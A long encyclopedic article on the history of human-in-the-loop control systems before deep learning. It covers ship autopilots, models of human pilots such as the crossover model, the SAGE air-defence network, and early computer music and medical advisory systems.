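# Human-in-the-loop systems before deep learning: aerospace, maritime, medical and music applications

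## What is a human in the loop?

A human in the loop is a person whose input an automatic system needs, or whose input can change what the system does. The phrase comes from control engineering, the study of how to make machines hold a course, a speed or a temperature. Between the 1920s and the 2000s, engineers, doctors and musicians built many systems with a human in the loop. Helmsmen stood by automatic steering gear, radar operators told air-defence computers which blip was which aircraft, doctors read diagnoses from a program, and soloists played with computers that followed them through the score. Most of this work came before deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on very large data sets and became the main method in much of artificial intelligence after about 2012.

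### The loop

If a timer runs a heater for an hour every morning, the room gets the same hour of heat in January and in June. Engineers call this open-loop control because the room's temperature doesn't affect what the heater does. A thermostat closes the loop by measuring the temperature, comparing it with the temperature somebody has chosen, and switching the heater on or off according to the difference, which engineers call the error. The heat changes the room's temperature and the thermostat measures it again, so the result of each action determines the next one. Feedback is the return of that result to the start of the loop.

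A person can replace the thermostat by turning the heater on when she feels cold and off when the room gets stuffy. The loop is still closed, but it now runs through a person, which is the literal meaning of "human in the loop".

Closed loops are much older than the word "feedback". Bissell's *A History of Automatic Control* traces them to the float valves of Greek and Arab water clocks, and credits the first independent European feedback device to Cornelius Drebbel (1572–1633), whose thermometer worked a valve in a furnace flue. The word came from electronics. According to the language blog Grammarphobia (2019), the Oxford English Dictionary's first citation, from November 1920, is for a circuit that returns part of its output to its input.

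Closing a loop can make a system overshoot its target. A radiator goes on giving off heat after the thermostat has cut the supply, so the room gets too warm and then cools too far. Nineteenth-century steam-engine governors had a similar fault, which made the engine's speed swing above and below the intended level. A person in the loop adds her own reaction delay, but she can also look ahead. If she knows the radiator, she can turn it off before the room is warm enough. According to Smith (1967), in *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems*, a report for NASA, ordinary control hardware responds to the current error, while a person compares the state she wants with the state that will come about if she does nothing.

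### Six roles

The person at the heater switch is a continuous controller. She corrects the error all the time, as a driver does when steering, and engineers call this manual control. Anti-aircraft crews in the Second World War did the same under much harder conditions. *A Study of Antiaircraft Tracking* (Atanasoff, Gaskill and colleagues, 1945) describes a typical installation with three such people. One kept a telescope's crosshair on the aircraft in elevation, another did so in compass direction, and a third worked the range finder. According to the study, all three did essentially the job of a servo-mechanism, a powered device that drives an error towards zero.

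In supervisory control, a computer runs a task for short periods while a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes. Thomas Sheridan of MIT named this arrangement and studied it in undersea robots in the 1970s. *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) quotes Sheridan's definition, in which the operator programs the computer only "intermittently" but receives information from it "continually", and the computer itself closes the loop.

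An approver has the narrower job of deciding whether the machine may take an action it has prepared. On the Apollo spacecraft, the guidance computer counted down to an engine burn and flashed a code on its display a few seconds before ignition. The engine lit only if an astronaut pressed the key marked "proceed".

An advisory system recommends actions, and a person decides whether to take them. Diagnostic programs in hospitals are the best-known example, but factories used advisory systems earlier. *Process Computer Control Concepts* (1959) describes a plant computer that took readings directly from the process and gave the operator figures on heat balance, yields and catalyst consumption. The operator closed the loop by using these figures to reset the controls on his board.

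A human who acts as a teacher changes how the machine will behave later. Rahwan's example is the button that marks an email as spam. Clicking it removes one message and gives the filter an example to learn from. In GenJam, a jazz-improvising program that Al Biles introduced in 1994, a listener rated phrases as good or bad while the program played, and the ratings determined which phrases survived to breed new ones.

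Finally, a co-performer acts at the same time as the machine. In 1984, Roger Dannenberg demonstrated a program that listened to a soloist, tracked the soloist's position in the score, and played the accompaniment in time with them. The soloist could also hear the accompaniment and adjust to it, so each was part of the other's feedback loop, which makes "operator" a poor word for the soloist's role.

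### Where the phrase came from

Engineers treated people as parts of a control system before they had a settled phrase for it. In 1945, Atanasoff and colleagues wrote of "a human being in a servo capacity". The phrase "in the loop" probably began as informal talk among engineers in the 1940s. Its documented uses in print start in the 1950s, when the US military was funding a great deal of research on what were then called man-machine systems.

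Some of that research aimed to make the person's part as small as possible. In *A Design Philosophy for Man-Machine Control Systems*, Birmingham and Taylor (1954) cited evidence that people respond more precisely, at least for short periods, when their task is simpler. They concluded that designers should shape the machine so that the human need act only "as a simple amplifier". By 1962 the closed loop was part of the field's definition. McRuer and Krendel (1962), in *The Man-Machine System Concept*, defined their subject as a closed-loop control system made up of a machine and an actively participating human operator.

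Two early printed examples of the loop wording appear in the *Proceedings of the Eastern Computer Conference* (1957). One is in the title of a paper by Corwin Bennett of IBM, on the "tie-in of the human operator to the control loop" of a navigational computer. Operators used a hand control to bring a target under the crosshairs of a bombing and navigation display. Older systems calculated with analog electronics, which followed the hand smoothly. A digital computer read the control only at intervals, so the target seemed to jump from point to point, and any movement between readings had no effect.

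Bennett's employer wanted the computer to run slowly so that it could be simpler, but the operator needed it to run fast. Over three years of experiments, Bennett measured how long people took to bring the target back under the crosshairs at different reading rates. They took longer at lower rates, but at about ten readings a second they did as well, in most conditions, as they had with analog equipment. Adding a delay of one computing cycle made their performance worse, and he estimated that the delay would stop mattering at about twenty readings a second. He also tried two ways of smoothing the signals with analog circuits, expecting them to help, but both made performance worse and he could not explain why. To an engineer in 1957, an operator "in the loop" was a component whose measurable properties determined the computer's specification.

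The other paper in the same volume, by Skramstad, Ernst and Nigro of the National Bureau of Standards, describes a simulator for "complex systems involving human beings in the control loop". The simulator joined a digital computer, an analog computer, a ground crew's radar console and an interceptor cockpit. Experimenters could have the ground crew direct the interceptor by voice or track it by hand while the computer worked out the course, or they could leave the whole job to the computer. According to the paper, engineers went to the expense of putting real people in simulators because the human operator is "extremely nonlinear", so nobody can test the parts of the system separately and add up the results.

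The RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, had already done something similar with whole crews. *Simulating Systems Expertise* recounts how psychologists and programmers there simulated a radar station under attack from 1952 to 1954, and found that they had to keep intervening in the system they wanted to observe. In *The Use of Man-Machine Simulation in the Design of Control Systems*, Geisler (1959) recommended designing Air Force systems with simulations that included people, long before the systems would be used. This method is still usually called "human-in-the-loop simulation".

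Smith's 1967 report for NASA, *Man in the Loop*, is one of sixteen volumes on spacecraft control. Smith wrote that the closed loop in early aircraft was unstable without the pilot. As autopilots took over stabilisation, the pilot became what Smith called a systems manager. Missiles, by contrast, began with nobody in the loop, and in the 1960s engineers were removing some of the missiles' automation so that people could take part.

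Since then, "human" has largely replaced "man", and the loop has become harder to identify. Stanford HAI's *What is Human-in-the-Loop?* applies the term to AI systems that include human feedback or intervention as part of their operation, including many that a control engineer would not draw as a loop. Office usage blurs the meaning further, since a colleague who asks to be kept in the loop wants information and does not normally expect to act. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and calls the metaphor misleading for today's decision software. It also suggests that a diagram by Sheridan may be among the earliest to show a human in a control loop. Bennett's paper, which also includes a drawing of a control loop closed through the operator, is probably older.

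Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, sort the modern meanings into three lineages. The first comes from aviation, where the human must prevent unintended harm. The second comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions. The third comes from machine learning, where the human's responses become training material. They argue that the user of an AI agent now has all three roles. The scheme is useful, but it has no obvious place for the doctor who receives advice or the musician who plays along, and those two roles have a history of their own.

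### Necessary and corrective input

The weapons debate also produced the related terms "on the loop" and "out of the loop". A weapon with a human in the loop attacks only when a person orders it to. One with a human on the loop attacks unless a person stops it, and one with the human out of the loop operates with nobody intervening. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military AI ethics, calls such labels "deeply ambiguous" unless the speaker specifies which loop is meant.

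*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) avoids this problem by classifying a person's contribution by its causal role instead of its position in the process. The contribution is constitutive, or necessary, if the process could not produce its output without the person, in which case it works as a gate. It is corrective, and works as a switch, if the process produces its output by default and the person can only block, change or override it.

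The difference between requiring approval and allowing a veto is easy to miss on the usual scales of automation, which rank systems from the person doing everything to the machine doing everything. On one well-known scale, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. The two levels may feel much alike to an alert operator, but if the operator falls asleep, a level 6 system goes ahead while a level 5 system stops.

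A required signature counts as a gate even if the signer never refuses. If a machine needs no signature and the person watching it rightly does not intervene, she has no causal effect on that output. Baum and Laux still do not consider her idle, because she would have corrected a bad output.

The answer also depends on the process in question. Their example is a car that changes lane only when the driver confirms, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. The same driver is necessary for the lane change, corrective for the route, and neither during the braking. This is also true of older systems. A diagnostic program can print its recommendation without a doctor present, but a doctor must act on it before a patient is treated.

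Baum and Laux would reserve "in the loop" for necessary input and use "on the loop" for corrective input. Engineers in the 1960s used "in the loop" more broadly. Smith wrote that the autopilot keeps a modern aircraft stable but that the pilot still "remains in the control loop". This broader usage suits the history better because a single flight can include both kinds of input. Where the difference matters, the input can be called "necessary" or "corrective".

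Smith also described how a corrective role can become a necessary one without anybody deciding that it should. A pilot is aboard for a particular purpose, perhaps to land the vehicle, and by convention he has command. Command requires that he can interrupt any automatic function, and he can take over a loop competently only if he has been following it closely. Since he must keep up as though he were essential, the designers "may as well" make him essential. Smith observed that pilots therefore acquire tasks that automatic equipment could have done efficiently. The last step is doubtful because it depends on the assumption that giving a person the work is the way to keep him attentive. Still, Smith's account is a good reason not to infer that no machine of the time could do a task just because a person did it.

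### What machines could and could not do

Before deep learning, designers mostly had to tell a machine in advance how to respond. They could give it a control law, a formula that turns a measured error into a correction. Nicholas Minorsky's 1922 analysis of ship steering recommended what engineers now call three-term control, which responds to the error's size, its rate of change and its accumulated total. Designers could also write rules by hand, such as Bissell's example of a train that brakes firmly if its speed is high and the distance to the stop is short. Or they could compute probabilities from small collections of records, as some diagnostic programs did with a few hundred past patients. Some controllers adapted, but in ways their designers had foreseen; the Sperry company's aircraft stabiliser of 1914 adjusted the strength of its corrections to the aircraft's speed. *Human-controllable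 AI* (2025) describes the resulting division of labour, in which engineers designed the logic beforehand and operators monitored the machine as it ran.

This left people mainly with perception, and with judgement in situations that nobody had written down. Atanasoff and colleagues reported that in tests of pointer matching, where someone turns a dial to keep one needle on another, a person did much worse than a mechanical or electrical servo. They still expected people to stay in anti-aircraft work because of the sensitivity of the human eye and a discernment that drew on memory and reason. The division was much the same in SAGE, the computer network that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed to defend North America against bombers. According to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*, the network linked 23 sites and processed their radar data, while operators pointed a light gun at the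 screen to assign identification numbers to aircraft. The exception is the musical soloist, who was there because she wanted to play, not because a machine could not yet replace her.

In order of date, the main systems and the people in them were these:

| Date | System | Field | Person's main role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920s | Automatic ship steering | Sea | Supervisor, able to take the wheel |
| 1939–45 | Anti-aircraft tracking | Air defence | Continuous controller |
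| 1963 (fully operational) | SAGE | Air defence | Supervisor, identifying aircraft |
| 1969 | Apollo guidance computer, first Moon landing | Space | Approver, and controller in parts of the landing |
| 1970s | MYCIN, a program advising on infections | Medicine | Recipient of advice |
| 1970s | Computer-controlled drug infusion after heart surgery | Medicine | Supervisor |
| 1970s | Undersea teleoperators (remote-controlled robots) | Sea | Supervisor |
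| 1984 | Computer accompaniment by score following | Music | Co-performer |
| 1987 | *Voyager*, George Lewis's improvising program | Music | Co-performer |
| 1994 | GenJam | Music | Teacher |

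## How did helmsmen and pilots enter the control equations?

The naval engineer Nicolas Minorsky began his 1922 analysis of ship steering with what a good helmsman does. According to Stuart Bennett's history, *Nicolas Minorsky and the Automatic Steering of Ships* (1984), Minorsky credited the efficient helmsman with well-timed "meeting" and "easing" of the rudder. The helmsman puts the rudder over to bring the ship back to its course, eases it as the ship comes round, and meets the swing with opposite rudder to stop the ship overshooting. Minorsky thought this was not "so much a question of intuition as of suitable timing", and he expected mathematics to show which timing was best.

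In 1916, while serving in the Russian Navy, Nicolas Minorsky tested how well the human eye detects slow rotation. He wanted to compare it with the gyrometer, an instrument he had invented to measure a ship's rate of turn.

Navies wanted steadier steering mainly for their guns. A ship that yaws, swinging from one side of its course to the other, spoils the aim of a long-range gun. Petitgirard (2015), in *L'ingénieur Nicolas Minorsky (1885–1970) et les mathématiques pour l'ingénierie navale*, also links the demand for steadier steering to heavier artillery, as well as to torpedoes.

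### The helmsman's rule

Minorsky wrote α for the angle between the ship's heading and her intended course, and ρ for the angle of the rudder. For small deviations, the ship then obeys

Aα″ + Bα′ + kρ = D

where α′ is the rate of turn and α″ is how fast that rate is changing. A is the ship's inertia, B is the water's resistance to turning, k is the strength of the rudder's effect, and D is the turning force of wind or waves.

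The simplest automatic helmsman would set the rudder angle ρ in proportion to the ship's deviation from course α, so that ρ = mα. The ship returns to course, overshoots, and keeps swinging, slowed only by the water's resistance. Minorsky showed that the swings die out at a rate of B/2A, where B is the resistance to turning and A is the ship's inertia. Inertia grows faster than resistance as ships get larger, so the swings last longer on large ships. This explained why inventors had fair success with such devices on small vessels and none on large ones.

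The helmsman's easing and meeting correspond to a second term, which depends on the rate of turn:

ρ = mα + nα′

When the ship is returning to its course, α and α′ have opposite signs, so the second term reduces the rudder angle and then reverses it before the ship arrives. Putting this rule into the ship's equation gives Aα″ + (B + kn)α′ + kmα = D, so the rudder adds kn to the water's resistance, B.

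Under this rule, a steady wind still leaves the ship with a constant heading error. Once the ship has stopped turning, α′ and α″ are zero, so kmα = D, or α = D/(km). The error persists because without it, nothing would hold the rudder over against the wind. Human helmsmen correct for this with "weather helm", a constant rudder angle that balances the wind.

Minorsky's solution was to let the deviation control how fast the rudder moves instead of where it sits: ρ′ = mα + nα′ + pα″. Adding this up over time gives

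ρ = m∫α dt + nα + pα′

The first term is the accumulated error, which keeps changing and keeps the rudder moving while any error remains. The rudder can come to rest only when the ship is on course, and by then it is at the angle needed to counter the wind. Minorsky called it a "remarkable result" that a steady disturbance had no influence on such a device. The formula is called three-term control and is now the most familiar in control engineering.

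Minorsky showed that the ship is stable only if (B + kp)n is greater than Am. If a designer makes m, the coefficient of the accumulated term, too large in order to cancel the wind quickly, the ship will swing from side to side. A signal lag T in the middle term also makes the ship less stable, because it reduces the damping by knT.

He also denied that any such device could anticipate unwanted motion, which he wrote "must necessarily occur before any controlling means can be operative". That is true of a machine that measures only the ship's heading, but a helmsman can see a squall coming. This difference caused trouble later, when engineers tried to describe people with equations.

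### The trials on USS *New Mexico*

The US Navy let Minorsky test automatic steering on the battleship *New Mexico* in 1923. The ship's electrohydraulic steering gear could move the rudder continuously, unlike most gear of the time. A gyrocompass supplied the deviation and the gyrometer the rate of turn.

Minorsky controlled the rudder's angle, an arrangement that does not cancel the effect of a steady wind and that he had called "unpractical" in 1922. In 1937 he stated that he had controlled the rudder's speed, but Stuart Bennett checked the circuits in both of Minorsky's published accounts and found that they controlled the angle.

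The first trials lasted only a few minutes because the *New Mexico* was on fleet manoeuvres. With the deviation and rate terms alone, the ship settled into a yaw of 2° either side of her course. To correct this, Minorsky could either strengthen the gyrometer's contribution or add a term for the ship's angular acceleration, and he chose the second because it was easier to install. He rigged up a rough version at sea and fitted a more permanent one in September. The rudder indicator on the bridge then showed no movement, because the rudder was moving no more than 2° or 3° and the indicator could not register less than 5°. The yaw must have shrunk as well, but the only figures for it come from Bennett's simulation.

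The acceleration term's success is a little odd, since in the ship's equation the term only adds to the ship's apparent inertia. It probably worked so well because real steering gear responds late, and acceleration is the earliest sign of a turn.

The Navy removed the gear anyway. Captain H. S. Howard later explained that the personnel at sea were "very definitely and strenuously opposed to automatic steering" and wanted nothing more to do with it after the tests. The Navy did no further work on it until the 1930s. Minorsky sold his patents to the Bendix Corporation in 1930.

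### The gyropilot

Merchant ships got their automatic helmsman from the Sperry Gyroscope Company. Elmer Sperry patented a gyrocompass in 1911 and applied for a patent on a "gyropilot" in 1914, but war interrupted the work until 1921. Sperry designed by intuition. A. L. Rawlings, one of the company's directors, called the gyropilot's method of checking the ship's swing an "unscientific dodge" that he had tried and failed to calculate. Minorsky did the calculation in 1937 and found that the method added an acceleration term. By then Sperry's machine was in wide use. Stuart Bennett attributes this to commercial skill and an established company, both of which Minorsky lacked, rather than to better theory.

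The company's own publicity gives a less flattering account of the old machine. In *New Automatic Steering Control System*, Jones announced an electronic gyropilot in 1952 and wrote that its predecessor, "Metal Mike", had overshot because it applied rudder only in proportion to the deviation. Rawlings's description and Minorsky's analysis are better evidence, since Jones was selling the replacement.

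Jones describes how the helmsman under automatic steering turned the wheel to choose a course, and the gyropilot moved the rudder. If he threw a lever from "gyro" to "hand", the same wheel moved the rudder directly. The lever selected a mode, a setting that determines how a system responds to the same input. Sperry's engineers saw some of the danger in having two modes. A switch kept the power off unless the selected course was within a few degrees of the ship's heading, so that a helmsman who engaged the gyropilot carelessly would not cause a sudden large rudder angle. On large ships, automatic steering limited the rudder to perhaps 8° or 10°, and a helmsman who wanted more had to steer in "hand" mode.

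### The person as a component

Minorsky had automated a person's skill, but designers of aircraft and gun turrets needed an equation for the person, because their machines did not work without one. A 1930 report for Britain's Aeronautical Research Committee called such an analysis "almost impossible", because a pilot who follows one rule in one aircraft will change it, perhaps without noticing, in the next. In *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, McRuer and Krendel (1974) quote and accept this objection, but consider the lack of a developed theory of feedback a greater obstacle. That theory was ready by the early 1940s, when armies needed data for weapons that required human operators.

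Arnold Tustin, a British electrical engineer, made the first such measurements during the Second World War. He studied gun layers, who turned a handle to keep a power-driven gun on a moving target. He recorded the handle's movements and the aiming error, hoping that the relation between them would be close enough to linear for the theory of servo-mechanisms to apply. In a linear relation, doubling the error doubles the response. The gun layers' responses were not linear, but a linear rule approximated them well enough to be useful. In this rule, the speed of the handle depended on the error and on how fast the error was changing, after a delay of about a human reaction time. Apart from the delay, the rule is the same as Minorsky's rule for the speed of the rudder with the last term removed.

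Tustin divided the person's response into a describing function, the linear rule that best matches what the person did, and a remnant, which is everything left over. Some engineers suspected that the remnant contained the most interesting human behaviour and that a better nonlinear model would explain it. By 1974, McRuer and Krendel could attribute most of the remnant in simple tasks to random variation in the person's delay and strength of response. A describing function applies to only one situation, so the experimenter has to measure again if the aircraft or the target's motion changes.

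### The crossover model

This would have left engineers with a different equation for every aircraft, as predicted in the 1930 report. In the 1960s, Duane McRuer and his colleagues avoided the problem by analyzing the pilot and aircraft as a single system, which they found behaves in much the same way across a wide range of aircraft.

The standard experiment shows the operator a line that wanders away from a fixed mark in an unpredictable way. He moves a stick to bring it back. This is a compensatory display, meaning that he sees only the error and not what caused it. The experimenter then changes how the line responds to the stick. McRuer and Krendel describe what trained operators do in three basic cases:

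| What the stick sets | Example in flight | What the operator does with the error |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Attitude control, with automatic equipment that holds the chosen angle | Adds it up over time |
| Speed | Attitude control, with automatic damping | Moves the stick in proportion to it |
| Acceleration | A spacecraft's attitude, with the damping off | Responds to how fast it is changing |

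In each case the operator supplies what the machine lacks, and the pair together turn an error into a *speed* of correction. McRuer's crossover model expresses this as

YpYc = ωc·e^(−τs)/s

Yp stands for the pilot and Yc for the aircraft. The factor e^(−τs) is a delay of τ seconds, and dividing by s means adding up over time. At any moment, the speed of correction equals ωc times the error τ seconds earlier. If ωc is 3 radians per second and τ is 0.3 seconds, an error of 1° produces a correction of 3° per second, starting 0.3 seconds later.

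The model takes its name from ωc, the crossover frequency. The pilot and aircraft closely follow target movements slower than ωc, but for much faster movements the feedback has almost no effect. The model is most accurate near ωc, where a loop is also most likely to become unstable.

Pilots adapt in this way because any good control loop must correct slow errors strongly, to keep the aircraft from wandering, but not fast ones, because the delay would turn each correction into a new error. The form in the equation meets both requirements. An engineer designing an autopilot for the same aircraft would aim for something similar.

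Adapting can slow the operator, however. One trained operator's delay was about 0.14 seconds when the stick set the line's speed, but about 0.4 seconds when it set the acceleration and he had to judge how fast the error was changing. Pilots also give worse ratings to aircraft that require this judgment. Birmingham and Taylor had wanted designers to let the human act as a simple amplifier, and these measurements support them, because the operator acts as one in the easiest case.

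### What a delay costs

Suppose that the error swings to and fro at the crossover frequency, where the loop's response is exactly as large as the error. A correction that arrives half a cycle late pushes in the wrong direction and keeps the swing going. Half a cycle is 180°. Because the loop sets a speed and not a position, it is already 90° late before any delay. The delay adds ωcτ radians, and a radian is about 57.3°. What remains is the phase margin, the extra lag that the loop can take before it oscillates without dying down:

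phase margin = 90° − 57.3° × ωcτ

With τ = 0.3 seconds and ωc = 3 radians per second, the product is 0.9 and the margin is about 38°. These values are realistic. McRuer and Krendel fitted τ = 0.18 seconds and ωc = 4.75 radians per second to data for a stick that set speed, and τ = 0.33 seconds and ωc = 3.25 radians per second for a stick that set acceleration.

If the equipment adds 0.2 seconds of delay, the product rises to 1.5 and the margin falls to about 4°, so every disturbance sets off a long series of swings. The pilot can restore the old margin only by slowing down to 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 radians per second, which brings the product back to 0.9.

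Slowing down makes the tracking less accurate. McRuer and Krendel's "1/3 law" applies to targets that move slowly compared with ωc. It puts the mean squared error, as a fraction of the target's own mean squared movement, at about one third of (ωi/ωc)², where ωi is the highest frequency in the target's motion. A fifth of a second of delay lowers a skilled pilot's ωc from 3 to 1.8 radians per second, which multiplies the squared error by about 2.8 and the typical error by about 1.7. The pilot cannot recover that accuracy by trying harder. Delays of several seconds, which the operators of remote manipulators would face, rule out continuous correction at any useful speed.

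A pilot who doesn't slow down makes the aircraft oscillate with his corrections. Engineers call this pilot-induced oscillation. McRuer and Krendel list it among the flight-test problems that this kind of analysis had traced to a cause, such as an elevator that could not move fast enough.

Researchers also used the model to measure people. They asked an operator to control an unstable machine and gradually made it more unstable until he lost control. The point of failure depends almost entirely on his delay in responding, so laboratories used the test to study the effects of alcohol, other drugs, fatigue, heat and noise.

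Engineers still use the crossover model. *Embodied Supervision* (2024) studies how a person watching an automatic system can follow it better by feeling its commands through the hand. In its simulation, the crossover model represents the automatic system, with a delay of 0.14 seconds. In the experiment that followed, a hidden human operator acted as the automatic system.

### Where the model fails

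By 1974 McRuer and Krendel considered the basic model finished for most practical purposes. They acknowledged that it assumed an unpredictably moving target, an unchanging aircraft, and a well-practised pilot who behaved consistently for at least five to ten seconds.

Much of skilled control breaks the first assumption. An operator who can see the target and his own position separately, as a driver sees the road and the car, can respond to the target directly without waiting for an error. McRuer and Krendel call this pursuit control. With more practice he can carry out a whole learned movement with little or no feedback, as in overtaking another car, which they call precognitive control. In one experiment, a person tracking a regular wave kept producing it, slightly out of step, after the experimenter turned off the lights. People can also revert to correcting one error at a time, as in McRuer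 and Krendel's example of a very drunk driver edging home along the kerb.

The second assumption fails when the controlled system changes suddenly. When experimenters switched a stick without warning from setting position to setting acceleration, operators noticed and began to respond within about a second, but they often oscillated for another 6 to 20 seconds before regaining control. A pilot whose damper or autopilot has just failed faces the same problem.

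Real flying also involves several loops at once, since a pilot controls height partly by controlling pitch. McRuer and Krendel called going from one loop to many an "enormous" step and wrote that researchers were still taking it.

In *Manual Control Cybernetics*, a review led from Delft University of Technology, Mulder, Pool and colleagues (2017) credit the crossover model with speeding up many innovations in aerospace. But they find that generally accepted models exist only for the single-loop task in which the operator sees only the error. Since hardly any real task is like that, they conclude that the field can model "only the exception in manual control, and not the rule".

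Part of the difficulty is mathematical. In *Manual Control with Pursuit Displays*, Mulder, Pool and colleagues (2019) point out that an operator with a pursuit display can respond to the target, his own position, and the gap between them. Because the gap is the difference between the other two, an experiment can separate only two of the three responses. A model that leaves out any one of them fits the data equally well, but its estimates of the other two include the contribution of the missing one.

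One way to address this is to assume that people first pick an aim point and then correct towards it as in the older model. If so, operators in the Delft data who used a stick that sets acceleration aimed slightly inside the target's movements, apparently to avoid overshooting. This is a sensible strategy, but the data cannot prove that operators actually think this way.

Neuroscientists have asked how people manage fast movements when sensory feedback is so slow. Scibilia, Pedrocchi and Fortuna (2022), in *Human Control Model Estimation in Physical Human–Machine Interaction*, survey the influential theory that the brain contains internal models of the limbs. A forward model predicts what a movement will feel like, and a second model delays a copy of that prediction so that the brain can compare it with the sensations when they arrive. In a rival theory, the brain uses no such models and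 instead shifts the positions at which the muscles come to rest. That theory would need stiff muscles for speed, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that skilled people keep their limbs fairly slack during fast movements.

The assumption that the pilot does not change has lasted longest. *Human as an Actuator Dynamic Model Identification* (2026) still describes the pilot with parameters that "remain constant" while a computer estimates them from data. This makes the mathematics manageable, but it leaves out the pilot's capacity to change, which made modelling pilots seem hopeless in the 1930 report. Mulder and colleagues observe that the ability to adapt to changing situations is now often the only reason to keep a person in the loop.

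## How did radar operators and astronauts share decisions with computers?

The crossover model describes a person who continuously corrects an error. Digital computers could take over most of that correction, leaving people to choose the goal. Operators of the SAGE air-defence network decided which aircraft to intercept, and the commander in the Apollo lunar module decided where to land.

### One track through SAGE

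Before SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), an air defence controller watched a radar scope, got the target's height from another operator, and guided the fighter pilot towards it by voice radio, according to *BUIC III System Analysis* (1968). SAGE kept the controller but routed nearly all of this work through a computer. The first sector, New York, became operational on 26 June 1958, according to Air Defense Command's *The Birth of SAGE 1951-1958*. A direction centre ran each sector. According to *Sage*, by three of the system's developers, Everett, Zraket and Bennington, the centre held two identical computers, one working and one in reserve, and more than a hundred officers and airmen, most of them at consoles.

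Hemphill's *NORAD Breeds Electronic Watchdog*, published in a Canadian aviation magazine in February 1959, follows a single aircraft through the system. A long-range radar picks up the aircraft, and equipment at the radar site turns the echo into a digital message, which a phone line carries to the direction centre. The computer converts range and bearing into the sector's map coordinates and displays the echo. At this first console, a photoelectric tube above the screen, rather than an operator, detects the echoes that follow and establishes a track. The computer then sends the radar site a request for the aircraft's height, which swings the height-finding antenna towards the aircraft. An operator at the site makes the fine adjustments and presses a button to send the reading.

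The computer now labels the track "Pending" and shows it in the identification room, where staff must decide whether it is an expected flight. Flight plans arrive by teletype, and staff punch them onto cards for the computer. According to IBM's *Introduction to AN/FSQ-7 Combat Direction Central* (1959), the computer continuously compares the plans with the radar returns and alerts staff when an aircraft strays from its course. To check a doubtful track, an operator sets switches on his console and points a light gun at the track on his screen. The gun contains a photoelectric cell, whose signal identifies the track to the computer. Within seconds a small panel shows the track's height, speed and heading, and he can call up the same details for the flight plan he thinks matches. If nobody can match the track to a plan within a minute, the identification officer must point the light gun at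 it and switch its label to "Unknown".

An unknown track goes to the weapons room, where the senior director assigns it to a weapons director. The weapons director asks the computer which squadrons have aircraft available and where and when each could meet the target. He picks a squadron, orders it into the air, and hands the operation to an intercept director, whose console sounds an alarm. Once the fighters are up, the computer calculates their headings. It can send these to the aircraft by data link, or the intercept director can read them out by radio. The weapons director chooses the tactics, and the computer recalculates the course to suit them. When the interception is over, the intercept director switches the assignment to "Return to Base", and the computer calculates their route back.

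People in this sequence had very different amounts of discretion. The identification officer used his judgement to match tracks to plans, but if he ran out of time, a rule determined the result. The weapons director could choose among squadrons, but only from the options on his panel. The computer could reject an instruction, and Everett and colleagues mention a display that showed the operator why.

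Equipment faults can also bypass human approval. In *Stories about SAGE*, Earnest (1999) recalls his work from 1956 to 1960 on connecting SAGE to Bomarc, a ground-to-air missile. A launch was supposed to require human approval, but the missile could only check for a pattern of bits. Launch commands travelled over two separate phone lines. If both failed, the receiver stayed connected to a dead line, amplified the noise on it, and treated the result as data. Earnest's group calculated that noise would produce something resembling a "fire" command in a little over two minutes on average. A couple of weeks after he reported this, both lines failed at a site in Maryland, and a missile raised itself and began its launch sequence. It then aborted, as the group had predicted, because noise was very unlikely to supply the guidance commands it also needed.

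### What the exercises showed

In a film quoted in *SAGE Talk Transcript*, the Air Force promised "the finest possible air defense against attack by manned bombers". The largest tests were the three Sky Shield exercises between 1960 and 1962. The United States and Canada grounded their civil aircraft while American and British bombers simulated the attackers. The military kept the results secret until 1997. Smithsonian magazine's *This Is Only a Test* reports that SAGE tracked less than a third of the mileage flown within radar coverage, and that the defence would have intercepted at most a quarter of the bombers. Nearly half of the low-altitude flights escaped detection.

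The defenders had prepared for sophisticated electronic jamming, but chaff, metal-coated filaments that fill a radar screen with false echoes, made automatic tracking so poor that operators had to track by hand. By the time they had a clear picture, the bombers were well within range of their targets. SAGE relied on computers to track aircraft and on people to decide how to respond. When automatic tracking failed, the operators lacked the information they needed to make those decisions, and the system was not designed for them to track by hand at the speed required.

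General Laurence Kuter, who commanded the defence, said that flight-safety restrictions and the absence of simulated nuclear explosions had distorted many of the results. That is fair, but leaving out battle damage must have made the defence look better than it was. According to *Operation Sky Shield* (Johnson, 2025), the exercises also exposed weaknesses in the tactics of Strategic Air Command, which gave up high-altitude formations for single aircraft flying low. This was a bad sign for SAGE, which was weakest against low-flying aircraft.

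The Army's anti-aircraft commander, General Mickelsen, had warned of this weakness in December 1955, when he said SAGE would be "dangerously sensitive" to jamming. He had an interest in saying so, because he was fighting to keep the Air Force's computers from controlling his missiles, but he was right. Earnest concludes that SAGE would have worked only in peacetime. Later exercises could hide this. Gary Odle, a weapons controller in the 1970s whose recollections appear in the same collection as Earnest's, remembered exercises in which the attackers always came in high, slow and through the middle of the radar coverage. His centre scored about 99%, and he thought the whole thing was a sham.

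### Licklider's complaint

J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist, joined an MIT study of air defence in 1951 and then advised the psychologists at Lincoln Laboratory, where engineers were developing SAGE. *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO* (Kita, 2003) describes Licklider's 1957 manuscript "The Truly SAGE System". The system he proposed kept SAGE's large computers, display consoles and long-distance links, but its users were scientists and engineers, each working on a different problem. In 1958 he told the Air Force that the original SAGE was "too much a matter of men aiding the machine". Its designers had meant it to be largely automatic and had brought in operators for whatever the computer turned out to be unable to do.

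Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) turned this complaint into a general theory. He distinguished three arrangements. In the oldest, the machine extends a person's arm or eye. In "semi-automatic" systems, people fill the gaps in a machine that "started out to be fully automatic but fell short of the goal". In the third, which did not yet exist, people would set goals, form hypotheses and judge results, while the computer did the routine work between decisions. People would also handle situations that are individually rare but together too common to ignore.

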